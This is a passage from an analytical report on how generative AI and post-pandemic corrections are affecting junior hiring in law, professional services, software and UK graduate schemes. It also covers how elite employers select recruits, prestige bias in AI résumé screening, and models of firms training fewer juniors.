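Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, about 540 (7.5%) fewer than the year before. This was their first fall since the class of 2014, when they hired just over 3,950. Their intake is still about two thirds higher than it was then.

These law firms choose most of their juniors long before graduation. Students spend the summer after their second year of law school working at a firm as "summer associates", and 97% of them get an offer to return as junior lawyers, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). The size of the summer classes therefore shows where junior hiring is heading, and firms decide that size when they recruit the students.

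| Graduating class | Firms recruited mainly in | Summer at the firm | Average summer associates per office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2022 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 9 |
| 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 8 |

So the firms that hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025 had mostly decided to do so in 2023. AI could have influenced those decisions mainly through what partners expected it to do later. A simpler explanation is that firms hired unusually many people after the pandemic, in what Gray and Taylor call the "talent wars", and then returned to normal levels.

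The decline may have stopped with the class of 2027. Firms made 0.4% more offers for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, and the share of students who accepted rose three points to a record 52%. If both figures cover the same offices, about 6% more students accepted a place. The median office made only four offers, the fewest on record, but the total could have held steady if larger offices made more.

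In a commentary for the Law School Admission Council, Leipold, a former head of NALP, expects law students' job prospects to worsen. The largest firms' summer classes in 2025 were their smallest since 2012. The law school classes graduating in 2027 and 2028 are also much larger, and the 2028 class was the biggest to enter in 13 years. With more students competing for the same number of places, each student's chances fall even if no firm cuts hiring.

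Law firms are meanwhile recruiting experienced lawyers from each other more often. This "lateral" hiring rose by 16.4% in 2025 at the 305 offices and firms that reported for both 2024 and 2025, according to NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026). Gray, who runs NALP, links the rise to reports that law firms are moving towards more senior staff. The figures only loosely fit the idea that firms are replacing beginners with people trained elsewhere. Lateral hiring grew by 44% at firms with up to 250 lawyers but by only 11% at those with more than 1,000, while the big firms cut junior jobs most.

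Gray and Taylor leave open whether hiring from the class of 2025 reflects a correction after some exceptional years or a lasting change that generative AI is helping to cause. They note, in support of a lasting change, that business employers took a smaller share of law graduates than at any time since the class of 1989. Law firms also cut entry-level jobs around 2015, partly in response to new technology and cheaper competitors, but it is mildly reassuring that the largest firms then expanded their intake for a decade.

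### Accounting, consulting and banking

Accounting firms, consultancies and banks choose what to publish about their graduate intakes, so most of the available totals cover whole sectors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, writes that entry-level positions in professional services, which include accounting, consulting and law, have fallen by 29% since January 2024. He doesn't say whether he is counting job adverts or people hired. He is probably counting adverts, because American law firms' intake fell by less than 5% between the classes of 2024 and 2025, and it would be surprising if the rest of the sector had done that much worse.

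Lichtenberg also reports that finance and information services have lost an average of 9,000 jobs a month since 2023, after adding 44,000 a month before the pandemic. These figures cover staff of every age and rank, so they don't distinguish between a bank closing branches and one shrinking its analyst class.

The most direct evidence about these employers comes from Britain. According to Imperial College London's *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026), some large professional services firms want fewer graduates and other early-career recruits because of pressure on costs and a smaller volume of routine entry-level work. These reasons are hard to separate, since a firm under pressure to cut costs has a strong incentive to find out how much of a trainee's work software can do.

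Some of the lost graduate posts may have become apprenticeships. British employers cut graduate hiring by 8% in 2025 but raised apprentice hiring by 8%. The 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members are mostly large recruiters, found that employers recruiting both groups hired 1.8 graduates for every school or college leaver, down from 2.3 the year before. In audit firms, where school leavers can train for the same profession as graduates, this shift affects who gets the junior jobs more than how many there are.

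Employers also ask more of the juniors they do hire. PwC analysed more than a billion job adverts for its 2026 jobs barometer. According to Lichtenberg, it found that entry-level roles in occupations highly exposed to AI have become seven times as likely to require skills that used to come later in a career, such as leadership and strategic decision-making. That could be a rise from 0.5% of adverts to 3.5%, or from 10% to 70%, which would mean very different things for an applicant. Employers can also add "leadership" to an advert without giving new graduates any responsibility for leading.

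### Software developers

Hiring of young people has weakened most visibly in software. *The job market for recent college graduates* (Conversable Economist, 2026) discusses charts in which the number of software developers rose almost in step across all age groups until late 2022. After that, it fell for developers under 30 but kept rising or levelled off for older ones.

The United States nevertheless has 7% more software developers than in 2022, according to the Washington Monthly. The total can grow even while students find it much harder to enter the profession. In a hypothetical workforce where a quarter of developers are under 30, the total would still grow by 7% if the number of under-30s fell by 15% and the number of older developers rose by about 14%.

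According to the job site Indeed, the share of technology job adverts for people with two to four years' experience fell from 46% to 40% between mid-2022 and mid-2025, while the share for people with at least five years rose from 37% to 42%. The share of remaining adverts, which should include those open to beginners, went from 17% to 18%. The *Washington Monthly* treats Indeed's figures as a sign that it is getting harder to find a first job. That may be true, but the share that fell was for jobs a developer would apply for after two or three years.

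That remainder may also include adverts that give no experience requirement, and a steady share of fewer adverts still means fewer jobs. Even so, the figures suggest that a graduate who gets a first job in software can't assume the second will be easy to find.

### British graduate schemes and the civil service

In the ISE's 2024/25 survey of British employers, graduate hiring fell by 8% (Tyler, 2025, *Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year*). Of the employers surveyed, 42% cut their intake, 25% held it level, and the remaining third or so presumably raised it.

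In the newest survey, published in October, ISE (2026) reports that graduate jobs have stabilised, although record applications and applicants' misuse of AI are disrupting recruitment. The survey covers 155 employers, which made 31,577 hires and work placements in 2025/26 and received more than 1.7 million applications, or about 54 for each place. Wonkhe's *A slightly better outlook for graduate jobs* (2026) describes a changing market. Employers cut internships and placements while demand for them rose, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). The cuts could hurt later classes, because many firms recruit graduates from among their interns.

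Graduate hiring can stabilise without recovering. HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* reports 2026 figures from High Fliers, a research company that surveys a hundred leading employers. The median starting salary is also due to stay at £35,000, the first year without a rise since 2022. High Fliers collects its answers in December and the ISE reports on the recruitment cycle that follows, so one survey can show hiring at a low point while the other shows that it has stopped falling.

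High Fliers' *The Graduate Market Report* explains that each employer gives the number of graduates it recruited in the last cycle and its target for the next. Only the first figure is a count of hires, since an employer can miss its target if business turns down or good candidates go elsewhere.

Job sites produce far more dramatic numbers. In August 2026 the site Adzuna reported 45% fewer graduate vacancies than a year earlier. Stephen Isherwood, the ISE's joint chief executive, replied that online adverts labelled as graduate jobs are a different thing from the jobs that graduates get. In the ISE's response he gives several reasons:

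- Graduates also apply for many jobs that employers don't label as graduate vacancies.
- Employers may advertise less often because each advert already brings in so many applications.
- Some employers approach candidates directly, for example on LinkedIn, and don't advertise at all.

The number of live job adverts can fall even when hiring doesn't. Suppose a firm hires 100 trainees a year through a single advert. One year it leaves the advert up for six months, and the next it takes the advert down after three weeks because it has enough good applicants. A monthly count of live adverts would show a large fall. Each advert may also be counted once whether it is for one job or a hundred.

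The 8% fall in hires and the 45% fall in adverts cover different years, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if graduate recruitment had almost halved in a year, the ISE could hardly have described it as stable in its survey of the 2025/26 cycle. Hiring could have been weaker at smaller employers, which the ISE mostly leaves out.

The Fast Stream, the British civil service's scheme for future leaders, received 72,691 applications in 2025 and recommended 754 candidates for appointment, about 1%, according to HRreview. That rate alone doesn't show that the scheme has shrunk, because it also falls when more people apply, and AI has made applying much quicker.

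The share of British graduates as a whole in professional-level jobs has also fallen, from 75.1% to 71.9% in a year, according to a 2026 presentation published by the London Mathematical Society. Even so, most people who graduated in 2023/24 had found work or gone on to further study 15 months later (Greaves, 2026, in *What do graduates do?*).

### What employers attribute to AI

Few employers say they have replaced juniors with AI. In October 2025 the ISE concluded from its survey that "no one is telling us that AI is replacing entry level jobs (yet)". By spring 2026, Imperial College London's summary reported that some large firms had less routine work for graduates. Either employers' views changed over the winter, or professional services firms saw the change before other employers did.

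Employers' plans and worries about AI are much more common than cuts. More than half of American employers have considered replacing entry-level workers with AI, according to The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026). When the ISE asked British employers about the next three years, 87% expected AI to reshape graduate and apprentice roles, but two thirds of those expected only minor adjustments. Legal employers were more worried than most, with 41% expecting significant change, as The Global Recruiter's *Impact of AI on entry-level roles assessed* reports.

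In a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, 46% of employers that had started using AI said it had increased their entry-level hiring over the past year, and 13% said it had reduced it. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work, an American research body, ran the survey. The *Washington Monthly*, which reported the results, discloses that Strada has supported the magazine.

The reasons behind these answers resemble the reallocation effect in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, where AI lets juniors take over some of their senior colleagues' work. In the Strada survey, 42% of executives said AI had expanded the analytical and judgement-based work they ask of entry-level staff, and 41% said it had removed routine and administrative tasks. Andrew Hanson, who led the research, said entry-level roles are becoming more like mid-level ones. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no clear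 sign of this shift in job adverts.

Strada's result is hard to reconcile with the 9% relative fall in junior employment that the same two economists found at firms adopting AI. Firm size may explain the difference. If 46 small firms each hire one extra junior while 13 large firms each hire ten fewer, most of the firms whose hiring changed have hired more juniors, but there are 84 fewer junior jobs overall. Executives may also credit AI with hiring caused by rising orders. Strada's AI users probably include firms that have done little more than buy chatbot subscriptions, which made almost no difference to hiring in Denmark.

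Some employers have kept or raised their graduate intake without mentioning AI. American law firms with 101 to 250 lawyers hired 1,418 graduates from the class of 2025, seven more than the year before and the most since the class of 2008. The share of law offices recruiting final-year students rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. NALP considers 22% normal for recent years and thinks the rise came partly from offices recruiting strong candidates who had lost federal job offers.

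### Results by degree subject

If AI is closing off particular careers, graduates in the subjects that lead to them should be struggling most. The Economist tested this with ten years of surveys in which American universities ask new graduates whether they are working, unemployed or studying. Between 2022 and 2024, the full-time employment rate fell by 6.6 percentage points in the fifth of subjects most exposed to AI, such as computer science and computer engineering, compared with 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth, which includes education, philosophy and civil engineering.

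In newer data from 13 universities, the full-time employment rate for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had been stable, then fell from nearly 70% to 55% over the three years up to the class of 2025. This is one of the sharpest falls in any of the evidence on graduates. The data cover people who had just left university, whereas the payroll study sorts people only by age.

The 13 universities are a small group, so their fall to 55% can't simply be read as a continuation of the national series. A graduate who starts a master's degree because jobs are scarce lowers the full-time employment rate just as an unemployed one does. The most exposed fifth is also weighted heavily toward computing, the field with the biggest hiring boom and bust. The economist David Deming told NPR that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT was released, and he suspects remote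 work is a cause.

Employ America points out in *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* that the subjects most exposed to AI, many of them in science and engineering, don't consistently have the highest unemployment rates.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a more careful test that is still under way, calculates each subject's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread. If half the graduates in a subject became programmers, with an exposure score of 0.8, and half became teachers, with a score of 0.2, the subject's exposure would be 0.5. Because the calculation uses earlier graduates, students who later avoided the jobs AI affected can't distort it.

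The paper then follows each subject's graduates in Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau dataset that links university records to earnings. It compares their employment and earnings at fixed points after graduation, how long they took to find a first job, and how often they changed jobs. It also separates subjects that lead to a narrow set of exposed jobs from subjects that leave graduates with safer alternatives. The teachers and programmers in the example have other options, whereas a subject where every graduate becomes an analyst with a score of 0.5 has the same average but offers no obvious alternative. The June 2026 abstract describes this design but gives no results.

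Undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 11% in 2025 and enrolment in computer programming by 26%, The Economist reports. Goldman Sachs has matched more than 180 subjects to the jobs their graduates do and to those jobs' risk of automation. According to Fortune (2026), the bank's analyst wrote that students usually take a few years to react to a weak job market, partly because they find it hard to change subject midway, but that publicity about AI may be making them react faster.

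If far fewer people graduate in computer science in 2029, a larger share of them may find jobs even if employers hire no more than they do now, much as a small class raised the employment rate in law. Anyone who tracks only the employment rate could then wrongly conclude that hiring had recovered.

### Three million more white-collar jobs, or 1.5 million missing

Reports about white-collar work as a whole seem to contradict each other. The *Washington Monthly* says the American economy has added about 3 million white-collar jobs since ChatGPT arrived, while blue-collar employment has stayed flat. But in November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. Axios described their report in *1m+ missing jobs*.

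The reports differ partly because they use different points of comparison. Employment can rise by 3 million and still be 1.5 million short if the old trend would have added 4.5 million. That can't be the whole explanation, because the November report also found that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. If both reports covered the same jobs, employers would have had to add about 3.7 million white-collar jobs in the five months between ChatGPT's launch and April 2023, far more than the whole economy adds in five months.

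The two reports must be using different definitions of white-collar work, because they roughly agree on how many jobs the economy has added. The November report found that the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, which makes a net gain of 3.7 million. The *Washington Monthly* reports a gain of similar size but classifies almost all of it as white-collar.

Jobs in health care and education are the most likely to be reclassified. Nurses and teachers have degrees and professional jobs but don't work in offices, so a researcher could reasonably classify them either way. The *Washington Monthly* includes radiologists among its examples of growing occupations. EPI finds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years, which would be surprising if the jobs open to people with degrees were shrinking in all fields.

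The narrower count is more relevant to someone who hopes to become a law firm partner or finance director, and the broader count to a future hospital consultant. The November report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring, which matches the payroll records for young workers, and names AI as a possible cause.

The size of the shortfall depends on the trend the researchers extended. If white-collar employment was exactly on trend in April 2023, a fall of 0.7 million and a shortfall of 1.5 million imply that the trend added 0.8 million jobs in about three and a half years, which is modest growth. If the pandemic hiring boom had already pushed employment above the trend by then, the trend would have to be steeper to produce the same shortfall.

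## Who gets the remaining junior jobs

Elite employers' hiring methods favoured students from a few universities and well-off families long before generative AI. AI could strengthen that preference in four ways: employers rank applicants more strictly because there are fewer places, written applications become less informative, employers ask beginners for experience or a second degree, and software does the initial screening. The evidence is strongest on written applications and weakest on demands for experience or a second degree.

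### How elite employers chose recruits before AI

Lauren Rivera, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studied hiring at investment banks, consultancies and law firms for her 2015 book *Pedigree*. She interviewed 120 people who made hiring decisions, attended recruiting events and worked in a top firm's human resources department, according to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field*. She spent nine months inside the firm. Marketplace's *How elite students get elite jobs* (2015) reports her view that such employers may be missing some of the best people.

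Each firm in Rivera's *Pedigree* took most of its recruits from a few "core" universities and considered a few "target" ones if the core fell short, according to the Times Higher Education review. In effect, the firms left the first round of selection to university admissions officers. "Number one people go to number one schools," one lawyer told Rivera. Among applicants, the right extracurricular activities counted for more than grades. Farrell's interview with Rivera was headlined "Why are working class kids less likely to get elite jobs ..."

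Contacts and interviews can add to this advantage. A friend inside the firm can get an application read when a recruiter would otherwise skip it, and informal interviews let interviewers favour people with backgrounds like their own. Rivera has argued for more standardised interviews, according to NYU Law. Internships move the selection earlier. American law firms offer permanent jobs to nearly all their summer associates, so a student who doesn't get a summer place usually won't get a permanent job there.

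Attending a top university helps a lot in getting an elite job. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) studied the 12 "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Students at these colleges were unusually able to begin with, so comparing them with all other graduates would exaggerate the colleges' effect. The paper instead linked admissions records to tax records and compared waitlisted applicants whom a college admitted with those it rejected. Other Ivy-Plus colleges were no more likely to admit the first group than the second, which suggests that the choice was close to arbitrary.

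Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading state university tripled a student's chance of working at a prestigious firm and nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school. It also raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 60% (50% in a later version of the study's abstract), but it hardly changed average earnings.

The tripling is somewhat circular because of how Chetty and colleagues defined a prestigious firm. They ranked employers by how heavily the firms recruited from Ivy-Plus colleges compared with leading state universities, adjusted for pay, and left out each student's own college. The tripling therefore partly reflects Ivy-Plus graduates working where other Ivy-Plus graduates work. Outside rankings give the list some support. Four of its five largest consulting firms are also among the top five in a published ranking, though for law firms the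 overlap is only five of the largest ten.

Children from the richest 1% of families are more than twice as likely to attend these colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. Most of the difference comes from admissions, where the colleges favour alumni's children, athletes and applicants with strong non-academic records. None of these factors predicts later success, but high academic ratings do. Applicants with high academic ratings are 7.3 percentage points more likely to work at a prestigious firm, compared with an average of 22.4%, according to Opportunity Insights (2023). A bank that recruits by university name therefore gets able people, but from a pool that college admissions have skewed towards the rich.

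### Fewer places and shorter lists of universities

Suppose a firm hires 100 graduates a year, 60 from its core universities and 40 from elsewhere. It then cuts its intake to 70 and fills places from its core universities first. Those universities still supply 60, and graduates of other universities get 10 places instead of 40. Their places fall by 75%, although the firm cut hiring by 30%. An even cut would have left them 28 places.

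Recruiters seem to be focusing on fewer universities. The research firm Veris Insights surveyed more than 150 companies in 2025 and found that 26% recruited only from a shortlist of universities, up from 17% in 2022. *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) reports that most of the other companies also favored certain universities but accepted applications from elsewhere. GE Appliances used to visit 45 to 50 campuses a year and now visits 15. McKinsey holds recruitment events at 20 universities and has removed the sentence "We hire people, not degrees" from its careers page.

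The survey sampled only 150 companies, so the rise comes to about 13 of them. Besides AI, recruiters also cite the cost of campus visits, a preference for meeting students in person and less interest in diversity. Slashdot's *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List* reports that the share of employers who treated diversity as a priority when choosing universities fell from nearly 60% to 31% over the same three years. That is a much larger change than the growth in shortlists.

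Recruitment researchers told Angelo that firms are returning to their habits of 2018 and 2019. Employers were competing for staff then, so a shortage of places can't be the only reason they keep short lists.

### Applications that all read well

Employers have traditionally learned something from a good application letter even when the job involves no writing. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains this by arguing that an action reveals ability if it takes able people less effort than others. Suppose a strong candidate needs one hour to tailor a letter to a job and a weak one needs four. Strong candidates will be much more likely to do it, so a tailored letter suggests a strong candidate. If a chatbot can write the letter in ten seconds for either of them, employers can no longer learn much from it.

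Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for one-off jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application includes a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they responded to the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring.

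After ChatGPT's release, employers on the site started to rely less on what applicants wrote and more on their records. Before the release, when the average winning bid was $113, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26. After March 2024, it helped only as much as lowering the bid by $15. The value of a similar difference in the worker's reputation score, which depends mostly on past work on the site, rose from $28 to $46.

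Galdin and Silbert also used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market where proposals carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often, while average pay fell by 5%. Able workers lose out because they tend to charge more and, without a convincing proposal, struggle to show that they are worth it. This is an extreme case, since proposals still had some influence in 2024.

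*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer became 52% weaker, and employers paid more attention to work histories. The two studies agree closely, but both use data from the same company.

Hiring a freelancer for a $113 job is very different from choosing a trainee lawyer, whom the firm will interview and may employ for years. New graduates also have no customer ratings. The nearest equivalents are their university's name, internships and a recommendation from someone the employer trusts. Angelo reports that some recruiters fall back on university prestige when AI has made résumés almost identical, as the freelance results would suggest. No comparable study has measured how far graduate recruiters have shifted this way.

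### Asking beginners for experience or another degree

Employers have two reasons to ask more of beginners. If AI does the routine work, the remaining tasks need more judgement, and when hundreds of people apply, employers can set stricter requirements and still fill the job. Meeting those requirements can be expensive. A master's degree means fees and a year without pay, and an internship in an expensive city may require help from parents. In the comment piece *Educating for the AI economy*, Subic imagines a law graduate from Birmingham who can't find the paralegal job that would once have been the way in. A well-connected graduate may have other ways into the profession.

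Some employers expect to favor experienced people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey in which 31.3% of companies expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected an increase. Companies were more optimistic about hiring experienced staff, although "no effect" was the most common answer for both groups. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners.

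Direct evidence on job requirements is mostly anecdotal. Dhruv, who studied information systems at New York University and applied for about 8,000 jobs, told Nikkei Asia that knowing a programming language and a tool or two used to be enough, but entry-level jobs now require three to five years' experience. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed the interview in *投8000份简历无果 美名校毕业生：AI成找工作拦路虎* (2026). Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) also described a higher barrier to entry. Two explicitly blamed AI, and three described a generally difficult job market.

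Job adverts suggest a less dramatic change. In Indeed's figures for American technology jobs, described earlier, the share of adverts for people with two to four years' experience shrank, while the share for beginners barely changed.

*Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* (Burleigh, 2026) cites data from the pay software company Pave on large public technology firms. Between January 2023 and August 2025, the share of their staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% to 6.8%, and the average age of all staff rose from 34.3 to 39.4. The rise in average age looks too large, because a workforce that nobody joined or left would have aged by only 2.6 years. Either the firms replaced a great many young people with much older ones, or the mix of firms in Pave's data changed. At large private technology firms, the average age rose by only a year and a half.

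The evidence on further degrees is weaker still. GMAC's *What employers really want* reports that employers still pay more for business master's degrees than for bachelor's degrees, but GMAC represents business schools and has an interest in saying so. Higher pay for those who get jobs also doesn't show that the degree helps people get hired. Dhruv went to the United States for graduate study and hadn't found full-time work. Jacqueline Kline, whom NPR interviewed, had a master's degree and several internships and was still looking. If employers begin to expect a second degree from a well-known university, they will favour many of the same people twice, because attending an Ivy-Plus college nearly doubles the chance of getting into an elite graduate school.

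### Software that sifts the applications

An employer with thousands of applicants can have a language model score each résumé against the job description, and have recruiters read only those with the highest scores. Outsiders' chances then depend on which details raise the score. The text used to train the model describes many successful people with Harvard degrees, so the model may give a résumé a high score for listing Harvard, whatever else is on it.

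Researchers test for such biases by giving a model pairs of résumés that are identical except for one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and seeing which it prefers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released over three years this way, using 24,024 paired job postings for each. The racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Models that favoured White-sounding names also tended to favour men's names. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor, and an employer who updates the software could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

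Language models' bias toward prestigious institutions may be harder to remove than their biases about race or sex. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Iso and colleagues, which found that models still preferred job candidates with prestigious educations after training had reduced their demographic biases. Developers have less reason to train this preference away, because employers can lawfully prefer Stanford graduates but can't reject someone for being Black. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had language models review scientific papers with randomly assigned authors. Papers attributed to less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field, and prestige mattered more than the author's race or gender.

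Older kinds of software can favour insiders too. Freelancer.com ranks applications mostly by the worker's reputation and past performance, and ignores the price and the proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 of the 29 applications for an average job before ChatGPT and about 17 of 63 afterwards. Employers were therefore less likely to read a proposal from a newcomer near the bottom of the list, however good it was.

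Human recruiters have the same preferences, as Rivera found, so screening with software could leave hiring much the same. But a student whom one recruiter underrates can try another firm, while ten firms that use the same model may all underrate the same student. These tests used invented applicants, so they don't show whether real employers hired a narrower group of graduates after they started screening with AI.

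### Why graduates of mid-ranking universities lost most

Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't gives some evidence about actual employment. They had the model GPT-4o-mini sort universities into five tiers, then repeated the comparison for juniors from each tier. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms in every tier. The fall was steepest in the middle:

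| Tier | Universities | Juniors' average estimated pay, 2022 | Average AI exposure | Relative fall at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ivy League and similar | $85,896 | 0.52 | Among the smallest |
| 2 | Highly respected internationally | $71,430 | 0.46 | Significant |
| 3 | Strong nationally or regionally | $64,042 | 0.43 | Steepest |
| 4 | Standard, lower-ranked | $59,885 | 0.41 | Significant |
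| 5 | Barely selective or unaccredited | $52,251 | 0.39 | Among the smallest |

Exposure to AI and employers' preference for prestigious universities could together explain why graduates of mid-ranked universities lost the most. Graduates of the top universities do the most exposed work, but prestige protects them. Graduates of the least selective universities do work that AI is less able to take over. Those in the middle do fairly exposed work without the same prestige to protect them. If only exposure mattered, graduates of the top universities would have lost the most. If employers had simply filled fewer places from the top of a ranking, graduates of the least selective universities would have.

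Hosseini and Lichtinger say that lower exposure may partly account for the smaller losses below the middle tier, but that it can't explain why the top tier lost less. Even below the middle tier, exposure explains only part of the difference, since it differs by just 0.04 between the third and fifth tiers, a fifth of a standard deviation. Pay may also contribute. Juniors from the fifth tier earn about 18% less than those from the third, so a firm saves less by replacing them with software.

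Graduates of the best-known universities may also be protected for other reasons. They may be more capable, or may do junior work that involves more contact with clients. Some may not appear in the junior figures, since the seniority classification can count a newly qualified lawyer as senior.

The finding is worth investigating further but isn't yet established. In the May 2026 version of the paper, it appears only in a footnote and an appendix, with no test of whether the differences between tiers could be due to chance. The tiers themselves are based on one language model's judgement. The average junior in the data started work roughly a decade earlier, so the figures reflect people in their thirties as much as new graduates.

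The result also covers only firms that adopted AI. Juniors from mid-ranking universities may have found jobs at other firms, but the adopters include many of the large technology and professional firms where elite careers begin.

### How AI could widen access

AI can also give outsiders some of the help that insiders get from their families and schools. A student who knows no consultants can ask a chatbot to explain how a consulting interview works, set practice questions and criticise the answers, for little or no money. In experiments with workers, AI helped the weaker performers most, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect among applicants.

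The two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) confirm part of this. AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but it didn't bring more interview invitations, because the gains were in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Better letters for everyone may also hurt talented outsiders, who have few other ways to stand out. On Freelancer.com, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability, so an employer who relies on them will miss many good people.

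Tests of skill would be a better way to choose among applicants than the name of their university. If an employer can watch an applicant build a spreadsheet or find the error in a contract, the university's name adds much less information. American employers report growing interest in hiring by skill, according to NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025). But NACE's *The Top Strategies Employers Use to Ensure a Robust Candidate Pool* shows that they still most often find good candidates by recruiting at universities where they have established relationships.

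AI makes remote tests easier to cheat on. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), engineering students and graduates in India said that most recruitment tests banned AI, but they doubted that the bans worked. Some then joined companies where everyone was expected to use AI. Employers can solve this problem by testing applicants in person or by testing how well they work with AI. Testing in person brings back the cost of travelling to many campuses, which is one reason employers are visiting fewer.

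Jonathan Adams, who runs careers programmes at the University of Richmond's business school, says in AACSB's *The Future of Business School Recruitment* (2026) that technology has made recruiting cheaper and opened events to students from more universities. Online events may let more students attend, but the Veris survey suggests that a growing minority of employers are becoming more selective about where they recruit.

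Small firms could offer another way in if AI lets people start companies that once needed large teams. So far, start-ups built around AI seem harder for beginners to join. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared them with other American start-ups of the same age and industry, including nearly 2,900 backed by the investor Y Combinator. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller, and the share of entry-level workers on their staff was about 15% lower. This implies about 36% fewer entry-level jobs per company, so it would take over 50% more companies to provide the same number of jobs. The people they hired were also more likely to have advanced degrees and to come from prestigious universities and employers, according to Burleigh.

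Graduates can also launch their own products. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and people working alone accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase, but teams continued to dominate the top rankings. Someone who launches a product alone gains experience and something to show an employer, but has no senior colleague to check the work.

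## What happens to careers when firms train fewer juniors

When a firm hires a junior, it gets some routine work now and perhaps an experienced professional several years later. AI can do much of the routine work, and firms that adopt it have been hiring fewer juniors, but they still need to replace the seniors who leave. IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 and has warned that a smaller intake risks a shortage of experienced managers within a few years, according to IMD, a Swiss business school.

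### Why a firm cuts training that it will later miss

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms spend too little on general skills, which are useful to other employers too, because a rival can hire workers after someone else has paid to train them. Suppose training a junior costs $60,000 more than the junior's work brings in, and a trained senior earns an employer $100,000 more than the senior's pay. Training is worthwhile for the industry as a whole. But if half the trainees leave before the firm benefits, it can expect only $50,000 back on its $60,000, so it doesn't train.

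Professional firms have covered the cost of training juniors by charging clients for their work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. The fees cover the salary while the associate learns, so the firm loses little if the associate later leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to justify the cost of training.

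Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that firms automate more than would be best for the economy, even though each acts sensibly. Workers learn by doing tasks and can use what they learn anywhere in the industry, so one firm has almost no effect on the total supply of experienced people. Each firm therefore ignores the learning lost when it automates a task, and no single worker can offer a pay cut big enough to change its decision.

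### The arithmetic of pyramids and diamonds

In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model how a cut in a firm's junior hiring affects its higher ranks over time. They quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who called the idea of replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. They also quote PwC's chief AI officer, who expects the traditional pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, to become a diamond, with fewer juniors than experienced staff.

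In their model, a firm has a fixed number of tasks to complete. Seniors get through more tasks than juniors, and juniors learn by doing them. Next year's seniors are this year's seniors who stay, plus the juniors who learn enough and stay:

seniors next year = (1 − d_h) × seniors + q(1 − d_l) × juniors

- d_h is the share of seniors who leave each year.
- d_l is the share of juniors who leave each year.
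- q is the chance that a junior learns enough in a year to become a senior.

The number of seniors is constant when arrivals equal departures, so q(1 − d_l) × juniors = d_h × seniors. The long-run number of juniors per senior is therefore d_h / ((1 − d_l)q).

Suppose 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and a junior who stays has a 5% chance of learning enough to become a senior. The firm then needs 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.05) = 2.5 juniors per senior. If it has 900 tasks, and a junior can do one and a senior two, it employs 500 juniors and 200 seniors. Each year 100 juniors leave and 20 become seniors, replacing the 20 seniors who leave. The firm therefore hires 120 new juniors, about one in six of whom will eventually become a senior.

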